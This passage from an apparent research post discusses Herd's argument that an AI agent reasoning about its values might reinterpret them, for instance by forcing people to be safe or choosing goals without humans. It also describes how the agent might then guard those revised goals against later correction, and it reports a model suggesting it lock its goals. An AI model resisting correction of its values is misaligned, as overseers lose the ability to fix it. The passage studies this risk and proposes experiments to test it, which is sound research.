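The risk comes from the cases the agent imagines along the way. Its training consists mostly of ordinary requests, so if it considers how its values would apply if it ran the world, it is relying on dispositions that nobody has tested in that situation. It might decide that being harmless means forcing people to be safe, or that it can choose goals without humans. If it wrote such a conclusion into its memory, it might then protect that conclusion from later changes, because it would now see it as its real goal. Herd's agent would therefore revise its values first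 and preserve them afterwards, like the self-improving AI in Omohundro's talk.

Herd thinks an agent's conclusions are very hard to predict, and his argument doesn't favour the total view. An agent that examined "harmless" might see Replace as an obvious harm to the ten, while one that examined "helpful" might decide that it was failing a thousand people by not creating them. Everyone an agent helped during training already existed, so training wouldn't settle which interpretation was right.

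Herd discusses several things that could prevent this. Training on long tasks penalises an agent for pursuing anything other than the task, but he replies that this pressure fades once the agent stays on task during training, so a stronger pressure in the outside world could overcome it. Developers could also train an agent not to question its most basic goals, or have a separate model review its plans. He expects such measures to delay the problem, but doubts that competing companies would apply them carefully enough to prevent it permanently.

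One commenter answers that reasoning about a goal is different from changing it. People can ask why they get thirsty, and even wish they didn't, but they can't decide to stop. Developers train models so heavily to follow instructions that this disposition may be just as hard to remove by reasoning. This is a good reply to the idea that an agent could simply drop its basic goal, but a weaker reply to the idea that it could reinterpret that goal. The same commenter allows that a model might find a creative way to misread its instructions. Another commenter doubts that a model's memory could easily override what it learned in training.

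In September 2025, Herd knew of no experiment that directly studied how reasoning about its goals affects a model. He had one long conversation with Claude Opus 4.1 on the subject, which he treats as an anecdote. The model could follow most of his reasoning but needed a lot of prodding. With little prompting, it suggested preventing its future self from reinterpreting its goals.

### A test of the move to the total view

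No published study appears to have tested whether a language model revises a person-affecting view into the total view, or how models answer the replacement choice. The closest work, *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025), adapts a psychological questionnaire to measure language models' general utilitarian attitudes. One part covers making sacrifices for the greater good, and another covers harming some people to help more. A model could agree that innocent people must sometimes die so that more can live and still hold the fixed-list view, because the people it would save already exist.

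A good test would start with a model that has stable person-affecting dispositions. Researchers could look for one or train one on many example choices, then check it on new cases. They would also need cases in which nobody dies, since a model might reject Replace only because it has learned to refuse requests that involve killing. The following choices would distinguish the main views. In the last two, the ten keep their 50 units each.

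| Choice | Fixed-list view | Total view | Average view | Critical-level view, threshold of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the ten with 1,000 people at 20 | No | Yes | No | No |
| Replace the ten with 1,000 people at 40 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Add 1,000 people at 20 | Indifferent | Yes | No | No |
| Add 1,000 people at 40 | Indifferent | Yes | No | Yes |

The researchers would ask for the model's opinion, infer its preferences from many choices, and then have it act. For example, it could divide a simulated budget between caring for existing residents and founding a new settlement. A change in its stated opinion alone would be weak evidence that its goals had changed.

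They would then use the case of Pat, Quinn and Ray to show the model that its view leads to a contradiction. Other copies of the model would get a version in which Pat has 4 instead of 2 in outcome C. In that version C beats both A and B, and B beats A, so there is no circle, though the text could still claim there was one. A model that responds to the contradiction should change its view after the first version but not after the second. If 30% of copies switched after the first and 28% after the second, the contradiction itself would explain at most 2 percentage points of the switching.

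Some copies should reflect without reading any argument, and others should read an equally polished case for the average view or a critical-level view. A third group should start with the total view and read objections to it, such as the Repugnant Conclusion. If every copy moved towards whatever it had just read, the experiment would have measured how easily the copies are persuaded.

The researchers could test goal preservation by extending Mazeika and colleagues' questions about futures in which a preference has flipped. In one future, the model comes to prefer Replace because an engineer has altered its weights. In another, it does so after finding a mistake in its reasoning. A model that objects equally to both is preserving its current values, while one that objects only to the first is open to changing them when it finds a mistake.

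Finally, the researchers would repeat the choices in new conversations, first with no memory of the argument, then with the model's own notes, and then after training the model on its conclusions. They should also give the copies that had switched the best case for person-affecting views. If a copy returned to Keep as easily as it had left, it would have no settled view to preserve or correct.
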